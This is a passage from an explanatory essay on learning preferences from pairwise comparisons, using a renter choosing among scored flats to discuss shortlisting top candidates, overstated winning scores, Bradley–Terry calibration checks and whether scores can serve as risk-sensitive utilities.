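The renter can visit several of the highest-scoring flats before choosing one. In the example with 500 candidates, if the person examines the ten highest-scoring ones and correctly picks the best of them, the expected utility rises from 2.15 to about 2.85, close to the 3.04 of the best of all 500. For 40 flats, examining the top five raises it from 1.53 to about 2.0, compared with a maximum of 2.16. This is a larger gain than averaging ten networks gave, and it requires only a few visits.

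Choosing from the top five flats works because the scores only have to get a good flat onto that list, while the final choice relies on new information. A visit reveals daylight, smells and neighbours, which the features leave out. The new answers should count for more than the old ranking, since the top-ranked flats' scores are the most likely to be too high. Adding five answers to the 300 already in the training data would give the new ones too little weight.

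*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) provides some supporting evidence from real users. Its program chose one response from a list of 20 using up to 10 comparisons, or one image from a list of 40 using up to 20. It outperformed two simpler methods with people, as it had in simulations. However, some participants role-played an invented person, and the comparisons covered the whole search rather than a final check of the top candidates. No study described here directly compares taking the top score with showing people the top five.

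### Order or distance

A renter who is choosing one flat, and is sure to get it, needs only the order of the top scores, so rescaling the scores does no harm. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predictor's output to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games, only to suit the learning algorithm. They still needed the relative distances between scores, because the robot added up rewards over time, and one large reward could outweigh several small ones.

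If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the difference between two options' scores measures how reliably the renter chooses the higher-scoring one. The renter can check calibration by grouping held-out comparisons by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with its observed win rate. With 60 comparisons split into two groups, each observed win rate has a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, so the check will reveal only large errors.

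The winner's overstated score also needs correcting when the size of its advantage matters. Suppose the renter's current home is average for the list, and moving is worthwhile only for a flat at least 2 units better. In the example with 40 flats, the winner scores 3.06 units above average, so the renter would move. But its expected advantage is only 1.53 units, so staying is the better choice.

Even if the distances between scores are accurate, they may be the wrong ones to use for decisions that involve risk. If flats C, B and A have scores of 0, 1 and 3, treating the scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities implies that the renter would give up a certain B for a one-in-three chance of A, with C otherwise. The renter can test this by asking what chance of A they would need. If the answer is closer to two in three, the scores still show which flat is best, but the renter shouldn't use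 them to decide whether to turn down B and wait for A.
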